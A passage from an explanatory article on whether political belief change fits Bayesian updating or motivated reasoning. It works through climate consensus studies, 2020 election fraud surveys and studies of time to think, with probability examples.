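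If the misinformation counts as evidence that there is no consensus, the American estimates predict the opposite. The strongest free-market supporter's belief in human-caused warming should rise from 0.18 to 0.30, and the strongest opponent's should fall from 0.99 to 0.97. A Bayesian cannot become more convinced both by learning that a consensus exists and by learning that it doesn't. The likely explanation is that readers did not take the misinformation as a fact about scientists. Opponents of free markets, for example, may have seen it as an attempt to mislead them and reacted against it. But the graph would then need a separate variable for the source of each message, with its own probabilities, which would make it easier to fit to any result.

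These studies indicate that parallel updating is the normal response to the consensus message. A small group of Americans with strong free-market views and an active distrust of scientists may still move in the opposite direction, and averages by party could hide this. A direct test would measure each person's trust in scientists and belief in warming before the message, then their belief again afterwards. Researchers could also try to change people's trust. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* describes a planned American experiment that could show whether this is possible.

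### Two explanations for an election result

*A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager, 2023) reports a survey of 1,642 Americans on 4 November 2020, when six key states were still counting votes in the presidential election between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. According to Dartmouth's news article *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023), respondents said which candidate they preferred and how strongly, how likely that candidate was to win the true vote, and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. They then saw one of two maps, chosen at random, that showed either Biden or Trump winning the remaining states. They imagined that this was the result and answered the fraud question again.

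People on both sides thought fraud more likely when their candidate lost and less likely when he won. The changes were larger for people with stronger preferences. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues argue that people with certain prior beliefs should respond in the same way, even though the pattern looks like wishful thinking.

In their model, the declared result has two causes, the true vote and fraud. A person's response depends on three beliefs: how likely fraud is, who would win the true vote, and whom any fraud would help. A simplified version, in which fraud always decides the result, shows how these beliefs work together. If there is no fraud, the probability that officials declare Biden the winner is the probability that he wins the true vote. If there is fraud, it is the probability that the fraud helps Biden. A Biden victory should therefore raise a person's belief in fraud if

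P(fraud helps Biden) > P(Biden wins the true vote)

and lower it if the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a Trump supporter and a Biden supporter both give fraud a prior probability of 0.30. The Trump supporter gives Biden a 0.2 probability of winning the true vote, and the Biden supporter gives him 0.8. Officials then declare Biden the winner. The table shows how each supporter's belief in fraud should change under different assumptions about whom fraud would help.

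| Probability that any fraud would help Biden | Trump supporter's belief in fraud | Biden supporter's belief in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 1 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Both say 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.21 |
| Trump supporter says 0.9, Biden supporter says 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.05 |

The first row has the same structure as the wet lawn. Biden wins if he won the true vote or if there was fraud, and neither cause makes his victory less likely, so his victory can't lower anyone's belief in fraud. For the Biden supporter's belief to fall, fraud must also be able to make Biden lose. His victory then counts as evidence against fraud. The second row shows that the supporters don't have to disagree about whom fraud would help, but their beliefs change more if each suspects the other side.

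More committed supporters could react more strongly even though the model contains no preferences. A mild Trump supporter might think Biden has a 0.4 probability of winning the true vote and that any fraud would favour Biden with probability 0.7. After a Biden victory, that person's belief in fraud rises from 0.30 to only 0.43. If stronger supporters are surer that their candidate would win the true vote and that any fraud would favour the other side, their belief will change more.

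The possibility of fraud also helps sustain the belief that Trump really won. After Biden is declared the winner, the Trump supporter in the bottom row still gives Trump a 0.53 probability of having won the true vote, down from 0.80. With a prior for fraud of 0.05 instead of 0.30, that probability would fall to 0.15. According to Dartmouth, about a third of respondents attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud.

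Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues' model predicted the answers better than both models in which people's preferences bias their conclusions and simpler models that left out part of the system of beliefs. This is stronger support than the climate graph has, because the same people reported their belief in fraud before and after seeing the map.

However, according to Dartmouth's account, the respondents' views on who had benefited from fraud come from a follow-up survey of some of them about three months later. By then, everyone knew the real result and had heard the accusations that followed it, which could have affected their answers. The direction of the change in belief depends on these views, so an independent measurement of them before the result would be particularly valuable.

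### Reactions to the real result

Voters responded to the real election result much as the survey respondents had responded to the maps. PsyPost's *Trump voters' conspiracy beliefs about the Democratic party increased* describes a study that surveyed voters five times and found that, after the election, belief in voting fraud rose among Trump voters and fell among Biden voters.

*Suspicious Minds* examines the role of surprise using survey data from before and after the election. Voters who had not expected to lose, most of them Trump supporters, lowered their rating of the election's integrity by about half a point compared with those who had expected to lose. The model predicts this difference. If the Trump supporter in the table had given Biden a 0.8 probability of winning the true vote, the same result would have raised their belief in fraud from 0.30 to only 0.33. A theory based on preferences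 could also explain the difference, since an unexpected loss may be more painful and give people more reason to deny it.

That explanation doesn't work for the winners, since it is harder to see why someone would want to doubt a welcome result. Yet among people who had not expected Biden to win, his supporters also lowered their rating, by 0.28 points, and independents lowered theirs by 0.34. A Biden supporter who gave him only a 0.3 probability of winning the true vote, and thought fraud was equally likely to help either side, should become more suspicious of fraud after he won, moving from 0.30 to 0.42.

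Biden voters in the five surveys also became less inclined to believe that the Democrats had conspired, which fits the simplified model less well. In that model, fraud on Biden's behalf guarantees that he wins, so his victory can only make such fraud more probable, however slightly. Biden voters may have been protecting their party's reputation. But they had also had time to hear other evidence, including statements from election officials, so the surveys don't cleanly test how they reacted to the result alone.

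Some suspicion may not depend on preferences or prior beliefs about fraud. Petrova (2025), in *A common cognitive bias is fueling distrust in election outcomes*, reports research suggesting that the order in which officials release vote counts can make a legitimate late comeback look suspicious. That order doesn't affect who won, so the suspicion would be a mistake in reasoning, but even a person with no preference about the result could make it.

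### Separating motives from priors

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that most studies of this kind can't distinguish motivated reasoning from an honest attempt to be accurate. People who want the truth may still disagree about which sources are credible, and so react differently to the same report.

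Suppose a person gives human-caused warming a probability of 0.20 and then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their probability should rise to 0.50, but it rises only to 0.27. They may have sincerely thought the report weak, with a ratio of only 1.5, or they may have recognised that it was strong and discounted it because they disliked the conclusion. A survey that records only the two probabilities can't distinguish these cases.

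Asking about trust beforehand helps, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. If people distrust climate scientists because they dislike what the scientists say, the motive has already affected the trust they report. A Bayesian model that starts from this level of trust can then predict their responses perfectly, even if it doesn't include the motive.

The same is true of the election study. Trump supporters were surer that Trump would win the true vote, and Biden supporters that Biden would. At least one side must have been too confident, and preferences are an obvious explanation. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues don't deny this, and in a 2022 conference abstract they describe their finding as "rational inference from biased prior beliefs". Their model comparison is evidence that preferences added little to the *change* in people's beliefs once the model accounted for their other beliefs,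 but it doesn't rule out that preferences helped create those other beliefs.

Researchers can separate the explanations by studying people whose motives and priors would lead them to different conclusions, such as the Biden supporters who were surprised that he won. They can also assign a motive at random, as Gelpí and colleagues did with the threat of higher taxes.

### Limiting the time to think

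Experimenters can also vary how much people reason. On one influential account, people use their reasoning ability to defend the views of their political group. This would explain why Americans with better reasoning skills disagree more along party lines about climate change. If this account is right, giving people more time to think should widen the gap between the parties.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook, in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested this prediction in two studies with more than 2,200 Americans. Each participant rated three arguments supporting the scientific view of climate change and three opposing it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants had 28 seconds to read each argument and respond, while also remembering a pattern of dots. Others had no time limit. The researchers asked about both political party and belief in human-caused climate change. The two are related, but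 most of the Republicans in the studies accepted that humans affect the climate.

When the analysis controlled for what people already believed about climate change, extra time to think increased the effect of those beliefs, not the effect of party. The table shows how much having time to think changed people's agreement with arguments *against* the scientific view.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
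| Everyone who accepted human-caused climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| Everyone who denied it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who denied it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

If thinking mainly served party loyalty, both groups of Republicans should have become more favourable to these arguments. Only the deniers did.

Extra time to think had no reliable effect on ratings of the arguments *for* the scientific view. Bago and colleagues suggest that most people had heard these arguments before and already knew what they thought of them. In a further survey, people rated these arguments as more familiar. Across all the arguments, extra time made less difference to ratings of the more familiar ones.

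These results count against one kind of motivated reasoning, but they don't establish that people reasoned correctly. Someone can be attached to a belief itself, whatever their party, and use the extra time to attack arguments against it, as Edwards and Smith's participants did. This would produce the pattern in the table, but so would sincerely judging whether an argument fits everything else one knows. In addition, Bago and colleagues measured agreement with arguments, not changes in belief about the climate, so participants' ratings could move apart without their beliefs changing.

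Bago and colleagues also note that denying climate change may be part of being a Republican only for those Republicans who deny it. If so, party loyalty would affect only them, and the results would look the same. They prefer the explanation based on prior beliefs because it is simpler and because people also rely on prior beliefs when politics is not involved, but they accept that the data don't rule out the alternative.

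### Sound updating from unsound priors

A person can respond correctly to new evidence and still hold a belief that has no good support. Bago and colleagues give the example of a four-year-old whose parents and grandparents have always said that Santa Claus is real. When another child says he isn't, the four-year-old reasonably trusts the adults. The four-year-old's conclusion is false because what the adults said was false.

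Bayes' rule usually leaves open what a person's prior should be. Cook and Lewandowsky say their model makes the reaction of strong free-market supporters consistent with the rule, but they leave open whether it is rational to expect scientists to manufacture a consensus. The evidence for human-caused warming is just as strong even if some people have consistent beliefs that lead them to reject it.

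The claim that fraud gave Biden the 2020 election is likewise false. A Trump supporter who began with the probabilities in the earlier example, 0.30 for fraud and 0.2 for a true Biden majority, was right to become more suspicious given those beliefs. But data on how their beliefs changed can't show whether they had good reason for the beliefs they started with.

*Examining false beliefs about voter fraud* (2021) describes a survey that began three days after news organisations declared Biden the winner. Most Trump voters believed that fraud was widespread and that Trump had won. These beliefs were particularly common among those who knew more about politics and followed the election news more closely, so ignorance of politics alone does not seem to explain them. Knowledgeable people may be better at defending their side, or they may have heard more of its claims.

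In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined surveys with records of online behaviour around the 2020 and 2022 elections. They found that most Trump supporters came across little material online about election fraud, whether it supported or challenged the claims. False beliefs can therefore last even if nobody misreads the evidence against them, because many people seldom see it.

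When people do see it, its effect depends on their other beliefs. Suppose that the Trump supporter whose belief in fraud has risen to 0.66 learns that a recount confirmed the result. If they think a recount would confirm it with probability 0.95 without fraud and 0.30 with fraud, their belief should fall to 0.38. A second, independent recount that also confirmed the result would lower it to 0.16. But if they think the same corrupt officials would control any recount and confirm the result in either case, their belief should stay at 0.66.

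Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore suggest that changing such beliefs may require addressing several of them together. If the Trump supporter in the earlier example were persuaded before the result only that the true vote was evenly balanced, their belief in fraud would rise to just 0.44. If they were persuaded only that fraud was equally likely to help either side, it would rise to 0.52. If they accepted both points, Biden's victory would not be evidence of fraud, and their belief would stay at 0.30.
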